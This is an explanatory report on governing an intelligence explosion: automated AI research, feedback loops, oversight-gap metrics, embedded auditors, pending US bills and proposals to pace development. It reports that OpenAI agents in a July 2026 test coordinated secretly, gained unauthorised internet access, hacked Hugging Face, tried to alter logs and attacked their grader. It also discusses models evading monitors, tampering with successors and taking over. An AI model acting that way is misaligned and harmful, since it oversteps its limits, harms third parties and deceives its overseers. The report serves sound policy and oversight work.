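# Governing the Risk of an Intelligence Explosion: Monitoring AI Research and Protecting Everyone's Interests

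## What an intelligence explosion is and why it is a matter for governments

An intelligence explosion is a dramatic acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI systems themselves, in which advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. The idea dates from the middle of the twentieth century. It became a practical question in the 2020s, after frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, began to hand large parts of their own programming and research to those systems.

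### Good's argument and the present definition

Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writing on the subject, traces the mechanism of an intelligence explosion to a 1959 text by the mathematician I. J. Good. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) supposed that the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, and a "baby Newton" only slightly more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected this to lead to "an explosive development in science", meaning far faster progress than ever before.

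The version of the argument that people still quote comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

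Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good tacitly assumed the process would repeat, with a first AI creating a second, the second creating a third, and so on. But repetition alone does not produce acceleration. If each generation were harder to improve than the one before, the process could continue for a long time and still slow down. Much of the present dispute is about whether it would slow down.

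Good was also wrong about the date. In his 1962 essay he guessed 1978, and in his 1965 paper he called it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would appear within the twentieth century. He admitted that machines might never come close to human ability, though he thought this unlikely. He already saw a problem of government in the possibility that several such machines might come into conflict, so he wanted there eventually to be only one, "under the control of the United Nations".

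This section's definition follows *What if automating AI R&D [research and development] triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Good started from a machine better than people at everything. Chan and colleagues define an explosion only by the pace of progress, so one could begin with systems that are excellent at AI research and mediocre at much else. They concede that nobody has yet turned the phrase into a precise test, which makes it difficult to write into a statute.

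The related term "recursive self-improvement" causes more confusion because it suggests a single program rewriting its own code. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it to mean only that AI helps with AI research, which produces AI that helps more. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that this loop can run through people, AI agents, automated tests and computing hardware together. The loop is recursive because the gains from one round increase the capacity for the next, and AI doing a growing share of the research work does not prove that this is happening. Newspapers often reserve the term for the extreme case. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, for example, defines it as an AI system designing its successor without any human intervention. The distinction matters because a loop that still includes people could also accelerate.

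### How the loop would run

Chan and colleagues describe an intelligence explosion in two steps. First, AI systems become better and faster at AI research, which has the same effect as hiring more researchers. This larger workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again.

The first step could be very large, because software runs in as many copies as the hardware allows. Frontier developers employ thousands of researchers, while Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's hardware alone could run the equivalent of 20 million. That hardware can generate roughly ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models produce). In one set of research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. They divide the first number by the second and allow for an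 error of about ten times in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million researchers. The calculation assumes AI systems that are as good as expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's. It also ignores differences in talent, and Chan and colleagues note that a vast number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius.

In the second step, better software enlarges this workforce without new chips. Halving the computing power a system needs to run allows twice as many copies on the same hardware, and more efficient training methods allow that hardware to produce a more capable system. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI did all the research, even the present pace of efficiency gains would multiply the workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

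Older technologies have feedback loops too. Better computer chips run better tools for designing chips, but this has not caused an intelligence explosion. AI may differ in how much of the work people still do. While people do most of it, a better tool speeds up only a small part of the work. As AI systems take over more of the tasks, each improvement speeds up more of the process that produced it.

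### Software, chip technology and chip production

Better software is only one way to get better AI. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops by what the AI systems improve. In the software loop, they improve training methods, data and the techniques that refine a model after training. In the chip-technology loop, they do the research and design work of semiconductor firms such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML. In the chip-production loop, AI systems and robots mine the raw materials and build and run the chip factories.

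The software loop has the shortest delay. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and refinements after training take much less. Factories need many months to produce a useful stock of a new chip, and a new factory takes years to build. The software loop is also likely to start first, because the work is entirely digital and developers already have records of their own staff doing it, which an AI system could learn from.

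Outsiders would also have the most trouble seeing this kind of explosion, for the same reasons. Building factories is hard to hide, and chip-making depends on suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, any of whom might notice a surge in orders. A better training method only changes files on hardware the company already owns. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that an enormous acceleration could happen "in secret inside AI companies". Outsiders might notice it only when the finished systems begin to affect the world.

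The software loop is the least certain of the three to sustain itself. Forethought puts the chance that it would accelerate on its own at about 50%, and gives higher odds for the software and chip technology loops together. If the software loop stalled, an explosion could still come later and more slowly, with far more companies and countries involved.

### What could slow it down

Diminishing returns are the obstacle with the longest history. Researchers make the easy discoveries early, and computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed more and more researchers to keep progress at the same rate. Extra researchers also duplicate one another's work. The software loop therefore accelerates only if the automated workforce grows faster than the problems get harder. Economists measure this balance with a number called the returns to research effort, or r. Estimates so far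 point towards acceleration, but with very wide margins of error.

Compute, the hardware needed to train and run AI systems, is a second constraint because researchers have to test their ideas by running them. Millions of automated researchers would be waiting for the same chips if methods could be tested only at full scale, but not if small trials predict large results. Chan and colleagues find the evidence on this mixed. Data may also run short. They cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Developers have responded by letting models learn from their own attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check. This works in mathematics and programming, and much of AI research can be checked in the same way. In biology, answers often require slow and costly experiments.

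Some tasks are also hard to automate. Toner and colleagues explain the difficulty with Amdahl's law, a principle of computer science. When engineers speed up some parts of a system, the remaining parts increasingly limit its overall speed. If AI systems did nine tenths of the research instantly and people took as long as ever to do the last tenth, the whole would go only ten times faster. That would still fit a year's progress into about five weeks, so the remaining tenth would not by itself rule out an explosion. Tasks that may be hard to automate include inventing entirely new research programmes and operating data centres.

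Some processes take time no matter how many researchers work on them. A training run, for example, can last three months or more. Developers can partly avoid this delay by improving one model repeatedly after training, or by finding methods that need less training. It is unclear how far either approach can go.

These frictions do not settle whether an intelligence explosion will happen. At the Georgetown workshop, participants who expected fast progress and those who expected a plateau could each explain away the other side's evidence, and Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will show in advance which side is right. But they report broad agreement that an explosion is possible and warrants preparation now, which is enough reason for governments to take an interest.

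### What would arrive sooner

Many people want the acceleration because of its benefits. Chan and colleagues think an explosion could bring forward, by years or decades, advances that AI would eventually help deliver anyway, including medical cures and perhaps manufacturing that assembles products atom by atom. I. J. Good expected medicine to make "giant strides every month". A ten-year delay in finding a cure would harm patients whose diseases are now incurable, and any policy that slows research has to justify that harm.

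The dangers also stem from this compression of time. Ord worries that AI capabilities might advance faster than research on making AI safe, faster than a company's own deliberation and faster than society's ability to understand and respond. Some defences would keep up because they are also software. In computer security, attack and defence could both move at machine speed, although organisations would take longer to install the defences. The problem is worse in biology, where AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and inject it person by person.

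It is uncertain how abrupt an intelligence explosion would be outside the AI companies. AI systems that excel at AI research might need large amounts of new data, or long trial and error, before they became very useful in engineering or medicine. Toner and colleagues note that this lag could leave time for a response. AI systems might also speed up safety research.

Another danger is that people lose oversight of the research. Toner and colleagues expect automated research to produce fewer results that people can read and to leave less time to read them, while competition pushes companies to hurry. Researchers who no longer do the work may also lose the skill to spot errors in it. Losing oversight is especially serious if a system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developer did not intend. Such a system could tamper with the training of its successors or escape the environment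 built to contain it.

Something like the second has already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI set roughly 1,200 AI agents to work on computer-security tests, each supposedly isolated from the rest. Chan and colleagues report that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained internet access without authorisation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to alter the records of their actions. The episode shows that a leading developer's containment can fail against current systems. The agents were not improving themselves, and the episode is not evidence that an explosion is near.

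The third public concern is that an intelligence explosion could weaken checks on power. Courts, rival parties, competing firms and rival states restrain one another only as long as none of them can think and act far faster and better than the rest. A state with a modest lead in military research might turn it into a decisive one, and rivals who foresaw this might strike or threaten first. Inside a country, officials who had automated the main functions of the state would need fewer people to cooperate in order to seize control of it. Most of this risk comes from the software loop. In Forethought's analysis, it would favour whoever owns the most chips and the best algorithms, most likely in the United States, and could concentrate power in one country or even one company. Loops that run through chip-making would spread power more widely. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that rivals may copy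 advances quickly enough to preserve some balance.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists more challenges than these three, including space governance, the treatment of digital minds and even abundance. But these three show why the question is a public one. People with no say in the decision to automate AI research would bear its consequences.

### Why ordinary lawmaking fits badly

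Rules about products usually apply once a company sells or releases something, but an intelligence explosion could be well under way before any release. Internal deployment is a developer's use of an AI system inside the company, often before the public gets it and sometimes when the public never will. Toner and colleagues found that researchers often start working with new models before release, and they reason that a company might hold back its best model for longer if that model gave it an edge in research. According to Chan and colleagues, existing reporting requirements either cover these internal uses inadequately or do not specify what companies must report.

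In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic invited in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities were growing at about twice their earlier pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explained that this was higher than the figure Anthropic had published because METR had counted unreleased models. Anthropic then used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said that outsiders and policymakers struggle to gauge the rate of progress because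 most research happens inside the companies. So even though Anthropic volunteered to be examined, the public must take much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion on trust.

The other difficulty is speed. Mail & Guardian's *Should humans control autonomous AI?* (2026), a South African opinion piece, argues that rules take time while models can change sharply from one release to the next. An explosion would make this mismatch much worse. If progress were ten times faster than today, a law that took one year to pass would come into force after the equivalent of ten years of progress at today's pace. Chan and colleagues conclude that governments must prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. This would require legislators to act on a danger they can neither confirm nor rule out, which they are usually reluctant to do.

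### Four positions

Chan and colleagues are among those who favour mandatory reporting and auditing. They argue that governments should consider requiring developers to disclose how far they have automated their research, and should let independent examiners check. Others, most prominently Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, want developers to slow down deliberately so that safety measures can catch up. A third camp wants a ban or a halt. In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and prohibit superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across most kinds of intellectual work. President Donald Trump's administration has instead encouraged the companies to police themselves, which leaves the pace and direction of development to them.

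## The case for mandatory reporting and auditing of automated AI research

The argument for mandatory reporting starts from the fact that only the developers have full records of what their newest systems contribute to research. The central number in the debate is the returns to research effort. Chan and colleagues explain that a better estimate of it requires data on how companies divide their research spending among staff, compute for experiments and compute for the AI systems that do research. Most of that data exists only inside the companies. Some developers volunteer figures, such as Anthropic's estimate of how much research its Claude models lead, but each chooses what to publish.

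These figures are as useful to people who doubt that an explosion is coming as to people who fear one. If the data showed that extra research effort was producing smaller and smaller gains, or that a shortage of chips was limiting progress, much of the argument for slowing or banning the work would no longer hold.

Reporting would be useful even if no intelligence explosion ever came. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that governments begin with measures that cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks of automated research prove unlikely. Reporting fits well because a government would want to hear about incidents like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test, whether or not AI systems ever speed up research. IFP also worries about how unprepared politicians would respond to sudden harm. It expects the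 public to demand action, which might lead to crude measures such as a proposed ban on AI data centres.

### What companies would report

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics, which would come from experiments, staff surveys, records of daily work and company accounts. Most existing evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. A good score does not show how much work a company has handed over to its AI systems, or whether anyone checks that work. The table gives the paper's ratings of how feasible each metric is to collect and how sensitive the results would be.

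| What the company measures | How it gets the figure | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI performance on research tasks | Tests AI systems on work such as fixing software or replicating papers | High | Low |
| AI systems compared with people and mixed teams | Gives all three the same tasks | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Ability to catch sabotage | Tells an AI system to sabotage work in a sealed copy of the research environment and counts how often monitoring catches it | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
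| Misaligned behaviour | Tests AI systems for cheating, deception and sabotage | High | Low to moderate |
| Compute efficiency | Compares how much computing a fixed test score takes from one year to the next | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Staff views of AI's usefulness | Surveys researchers at regular intervals | High | Low |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Surveys staff when they approve a training run or a release | Low to moderate | High |
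| Researchers' use of time | Runs software that sorts on-screen activity into categories | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Defects in AI-produced work | Samples the work and records who reviewed it and when the defects came to light | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Monitors real work and logs each incident | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Compiles personnel records | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
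| Uses of compute | Classifies the jobs that run on its hardware | Moderate to high | High |
| Compute's share of research spending | Divides compute costs by total research costs | High | Moderate |
| AI permissions | Lists what AI systems may do and what approval each action needs | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

These ratings suggest why voluntary disclosure falls short. Companies can easily run capability tests, misalignment tests and staff surveys, and they lose little by publishing the results, as several already do in part. Records that would show whether people still control the research are harder to collect and more embarrassing to release. These include records of AI's role in major decisions, defects missed in review and attempts at subversion. A company that can choose what to report will tend to leave them out.

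*Measuring AI R&D Automation* urges companies to start measuring automation and governments to build systems for confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. The reports could cover AI's role in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, uses of compute, and compute's share of research spending. The paper does not itself call for a general mandate. Chan and colleagues go further and ask governments to consider requiring standardised reports to government and outside auditors.

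No single figure would reliably show how much of its AI research a company had automated. Spending on compute relative to salaries, for example, should rise as AI systems take over work from staff, but it would also rise if the company began a larger training run or if chips became more expensive. An examiner would also have to check what the hardware was used for. If a growing share of it ran coding and research agents for the company's own staff, while use by customers grew more slowly, automation would be the more likely explanation.

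Headcount can also be misleading. A company that automates its research should eventually need fewer researchers, but people become more valuable as long as some essential task still depends on them, so the company might keep hiring until shortly before it could do without them. Surveys cost little, but researchers may overrate a new tool, or stop noticing its benefits once they are used to it. Tracking how researchers spend their time is more objective. If they spent less time writing code and more time instructing AI systems and checking the output, that would be strong evidence of automation. This tracking requires software that monitors employees' screens, which many of them will dislike.

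Breaking some of the metrics down by team would also show whether some kinds of research are speeding up more than others, a difference that a company-wide average could hide. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suspect that AI systems may accelerate work on capabilities more than work on safety, because safety is harder to measure, especially if a system hides its misbehaviour.

The most serious weakness of the metrics is that most of them record automation only after it has happened. They could also miss the decisive step. If a single task, such as choosing the direction of research, were the last bottleneck, automating it might speed up progress enormously but barely change the reported figures. A government that waited for the metrics to show a problem could act too late, so they are worth collecting more to understand the process than to warn of its final stage.

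### The oversight gap

Several of the metrics help track what Chan, Padarath and colleagues call the oversight gap, which is the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. They define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, for instance by checking AI-written code for errors. They treat a company's capacity for oversight (its expertise, staff time and monitoring tools) separately, because a company can have the capacity and decide not to use it.

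A hypothetical example shows how these quantities can diverge. Suppose a developer has 100 engineers, who can each check ten code changes a day. In January, its AI agents produce 800 changes a day and the engineers write another 200. Half of the agents' changes affect something important, such as training code or monitoring, and company policy says a person should check those. That makes 400 checks a day, and the engineers, who have capacity for 1,000, do them all.

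By June the agents produce 4,000 changes a day, and 2,000 of them need checking. The engineers could check at most 1,000, but they check only 600 because they are also under pressure to finish a new model. The oversight gap has grown from zero to 1,400 changes a day. The engineers lacked the capacity to check 1,000 of these, but could have checked the other 400.

The share of changes written by AI rose from 80% to 95%, which on its own would not look like a crisis. Time records would show that other work was crowding out the checks, and the permission list would show whether agents could put a change into use without approval. The company could also examine a random sample of the 1,400 unchecked changes. If 2% had a serious defect, 28 such changes would be entering important code every day.

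The company might close this gap without hiring anyone. If an AI reviewer reliably cleared three quarters of the 2,000 changes, people would have 500 left to check, fewer than they already manage. This depends on the reviewer being reliable, which the sabotage test in the table would help to establish. Chan, Padarath and colleagues take this possibility seriously. AI agents leave much fuller logs of their work than people do, and a company can monitor an agent continuously, which employees would not accept. But a count of checks would not show any loss of skill among engineers who no longer write code themselves.

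The example makes the gap look more exact than it is. Real oversight has no common unit, since a quick glance and a detailed audit can both count as a review. People also disagree about how much safety is worth how much delay. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore look at changes in the need for oversight rather than its absolute level. A regulator could probably tell whether one company's gap was widening, but it could not fairly rank companies until they all counted reviews and defects the same way.

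### Examiners inside the companies

A company that reports on itself may understate how much it has automated because it fears intervention. To address this, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring certain companies to have embedded auditors, independent examiners who work inside a company with continuing access to its systems and staff. Alternatively, governments could consider requiring independent tests of AI systems before these companies start using them internally. They cite *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) by Miles Brundage and colleagues, which argues for rigorous outside assessment of safety and security at the leading companies.

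Supporters of mandatory auditing point to nuclear power and banking as models. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at nuclear power plants, where they can watch the daily work as well as read the paperwork. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, assigns standing teams of examiners to the largest ones. The inspectors and examiners are government employees, and both agencies recover most of their costs through fees on the industries they regulate. A plant operator therefore pays for its inspectors but cannot choose or replace them.

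The comparison with nuclear inspection is limited because a nuclear inspector can check a valve or a procedure against a written standard that engineers developed over decades, and no similar standard exists for automated AI research. IFP notes that government and companies have not agreed on any guidelines for managing the risks of an explosion in capabilities. The first embedded auditors would therefore have to work more like investigators, finding out how a company decides to give a new system wider internal use, where AI systems influence major research decisions, who supervises them and what has gone wrong. Access to the models alone would not be enough, since much of this information is in internal messages or in what staff know.

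Anthropic and OpenAI have promised something of this kind. In September 2026, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to embedded outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and reached a conclusion about the pace of progress that nobody could have reached from outside the company, though Anthropic redacted much of the evidence for it. The assessment also covers only one company for a limited period, so it provides much less oversight than a resident inspector would.

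Anthropic's worry about helping other developers is a good reason to redact evidence that competitors would see, but a weak reason to redact it for a public authority that can protect trade secrets. An auditor could give the authority a full report and the public a shorter one. If the company controls both versions, the auditor is acting as its adviser and not as an independent check.

IFP recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the US government, place its own staff inside frontier developers to follow their major research projects, internal deployments and attitudes to risk. These government examiners would not need a company's goodwill to win their next contract, but they would depend on politicians. IFP also wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official, which would increase both CAISI's influence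 and its dependence on politicians.

### What existing law leaves out

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, already requires large frontier developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" (quoted in Chan, Padarath and colleagues). But a developer can comply without revealing how much of its research is done by AI systems or how much of that work anyone reviews.

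New York's RAISE Act has the same limitation. IFP finds that both RAISE and California's SB 53 require companies to publish safety frameworks covering internal models, but that neither requires any disclosure specific to automated research. By IFP's reading, neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose that an internal model had reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. SB 53 does protect employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, so a whistleblower in California might tell the authorities about something the company doesn't have to disclose.

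Illinois's SB 315 closely resembles these two laws. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Chan and colleagues criticize the code along with other existing reporting rules, citing Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). The AI Act does require developers to disclose some information about their training compute, which many stopped publishing in 2024, but this information alone does not show how much hardware a company devotes to running AI researchers.

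### The American bills

The most ambitious federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. It would place more duties on larger companies, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks when releasing it. A "large" developer, with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework, submit to an annual audit, and report catastrophic risks from its models, including those it uses only internally.

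The heaviest duties would fall on developers with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period. They would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government, and give it access to unredacted records at any time. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict the model's use. Each violation of the reporting and verification duties could cost a company up to $1 million a day.

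The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House of Representatives bill, contains some careful rules on independence. A developer may pay its annual auditor's fee, but neither may have a financial interest in the other. Verifiers must disclose their funding sources. A verifier loses its licence if models it has assessed turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a strong reason to document the problems they find. Unlike a nuclear plant, however, the developer still chooses its verifier.

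The July text is weaker on automated research. It defines catastrophic risk as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model helps with a weapon, acts criminally without human oversight or evades control. A sharp increase in the speed of AI research would not qualify by itself. Developers must publish a report on a model's capabilities only when they make the model available to others, so a model kept inside the company needs no report. The responsible office could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. In a software-driven explosion, developers would learn to train equally capable systems with less computing power, and some of these could fall below the threshold. That may matter less for the leading companies, which are likely to use all the computing power they have.

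The Act would also stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office says this clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation, criticized the sponsors' broader June draft for overriding state laws. Leading House Democrats on AI said the draft could not serve as a basis for dialogue. If Congress passed the July text, states could not fill its gap on automated research.

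Trahan has since been rewriting the bill. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, the new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, widen incident reporting, and override only state laws that are less strict. At the beginning of December, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. The revision would fix the original bill's main defect for this purpose, but it might lose the bill its Republican co-author.

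The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is narrower and deals more directly with automated AI research. George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced it in August 2026. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the bill would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can do AI research on their own, and would require federal pre-release tests to cover this ability. Federal evaluators could also ask developers for internal figures, including estimates of how much work goes through without human review. In the invented example above, that figure would have exposed the problem. But Harrigan's office says that participation in the tests would remain voluntary, so a developer with unfavorable figures could decline to take part.

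The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June 2026, would cover models that companies never release. Its clause on automated research, as quoted by IFP, covers an internal model that "when unprompted" has shown that it can materially accelerate or automate AI development. The words "when unprompted" could exclude most of the relevant cases, because developers routinely prompt their systems to do research, and an intelligence explosion could come entirely from AI systems following their developers' instructions.

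In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a more direct framework. It would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The framework is a proposal to lawmakers and has no legal force.

All the bills will lapse unless they pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027. LegiScan's legislative record, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows that the July text went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and lists no further step. The sponsors will have better prospects next year if Democrats pursue the subject, since the party won both chambers in November. Lau and colleagues also report that Whitesides now co-chairs a new cross-party caucus on AI safety, which has more than two dozen members and plans to help write and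 advance AI bills.

### Cost and premature standards

The cost to companies seems modest for much of the list. They already track compute closely and keep personnel records and research accounts for other purposes. The expensive items are experiments that compare AI systems with skilled people and monitoring that can detect subversion, though a careful company would want good monitoring anyway. Chan and colleagues would reserve the stronger requirements for companies at the frontier of automated research or above some threshold of ability, which would spare small firms.

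Public money is not the main obstacle either. IFP has recommended a staff of 184 for CAISI and wants Congress to give it at least $84 million a year. That budget is about a fortieth of the $3.3 billion a year that a company must spend on AI development to count as "very large" under the FRONTIER Act. IFP expects that managing a real response to automated research would take far more money.

The harder problem is whether the government would have the expertise to use the reports. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, lists the duties the bill would give one new official's office: licensing the verifiers, reviewing reports of catastrophic risk, setting and collecting fees, advising on emergency orders, and receiving frameworks and audits. The office's rules and procedures would be due within 180 days. If it lacked people who could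 understand the reports, the government would learn very little from them, even if companies complied. This is an argument for hiring the staff first and phasing in the duties, beginning with the figures that companies already have.

Another objection is that nobody yet knows what to measure. A law might fix the wrong metrics in place, and companies would then learn to look good on them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues partly agree. They expect any set of metrics to need revision, and they warn that comparisons between companies could mislead without common definitions. Legislators can reduce the problem by putting the duty to report in the statute and the definitions in regulations. The FRONTIER Act does this for safety frameworks, and the new office would have to review their minimum requirements every year.

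Waiting for better metrics means losing early data. A figure for one month means little without earlier figures to compare it with, and nobody can later survey researchers about a past year or reconstruct reviews that the company never logged. A poor reporting metric wastes some staff time, but it does not stop anyone's research.

The objection is stronger against certification. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would have to judge whether a company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. There is no accepted method for this, and the bill leaves each verifier to propose its own benchmarks for government approval. A favourable verdict could give the public more confidence than the science supports. Congress could reasonably require the reports now and wait before giving such verdicts legal weight.

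IFP would mandate less than Chan and colleagues would. It wants Congress to protect whistleblowers and to require companies to disclose publicly how they manage the risks of automated research, report incidents to the government, and publish the documents that set out how their models should behave. It recommends that companies voluntarily publish figures on capabilities and the extent of automation. It hopes that employees will press their managers to do so and that industry bodies will revive the openness of a few years ago, when OpenAI published details of how it had trained GPT-3.

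The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because IFP is mainly discussing public disclosure, while Chan and colleagues would accept reports that go only to governments and auditors. But IFP's voluntary approach depends on companies agreeing that concerns about commercial secrecy are manageable. Anthropic took a different view when it redacted METR's evidence, and under a voluntary system each company would still decide what to withhold.

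## The case for slowing automated AI research deliberately

A government could use reports and audits to learn how fast automated AI research was moving, but they would not slow it down. Supporters of pacing want to deliberately limit how fast AI capabilities grow, so that safety work and public institutions can keep up. They want research to continue, but they disagree about when the slowdown should begin and how much extra time it must provide.

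### What supporters ask for

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks (quoted in Reece, 2026), but that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they thought no company or country could slow things down alone, and that they did not call for a pause. Someone could therefore sign the letter while believing that research is moving at the right speed today.

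In September, Dario Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He was convinced because AI progress had sped up sharply since the summer, as AI systems got better at building their successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

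Amodei thinks it made little sense to slow AI in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that time could not deceive or manipulate people to any significant degree, and he compares studying these dangers in them to studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models, however, misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He believes that an extra year or two to work on preventing misalignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

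Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators at each company. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a law instead. It would cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, general pacing of the frontier, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement.

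Paul Christiano would probably start slowing now. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's judgements of their answers, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, speaking only for himself, as the text published by Christiano and Wiblin makes clear. He sees a high risk that within three years AI systems will control events on Earth and nobody will be able to stop them. If companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance of such a takeover at roughly even. He hopes restraint will make it much lower, and he concedes that any figure is subjective. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within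 three.

Christiano argues for slowing early because developers and governments do not yet have the security, governance and risk management to slow down sharply later. He sees no evidence that progress will slow on its own within four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

### Ways to slow research

One approach makes further development depend on passing tests. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which examiners test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers, once notified, pause work on similar models. Researchers then investigate and reduce the danger, and work resumes when the models meet the scheme's safety thresholds. The scheme could be more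 or less binding. Each company could judge for itself when to pause, all of them could sign a formal agreement, or they could all hire the same auditor and let it trigger the pauses.

The scheme delays nothing as long as models pass the tests, but it relies heavily on those tests. In July OpenAI's agents tried to break into the system that was grading them, and a more capable model might hide a dangerous ability altogether. The pause also continues indefinitely if nobody can work out how to make a model safe.

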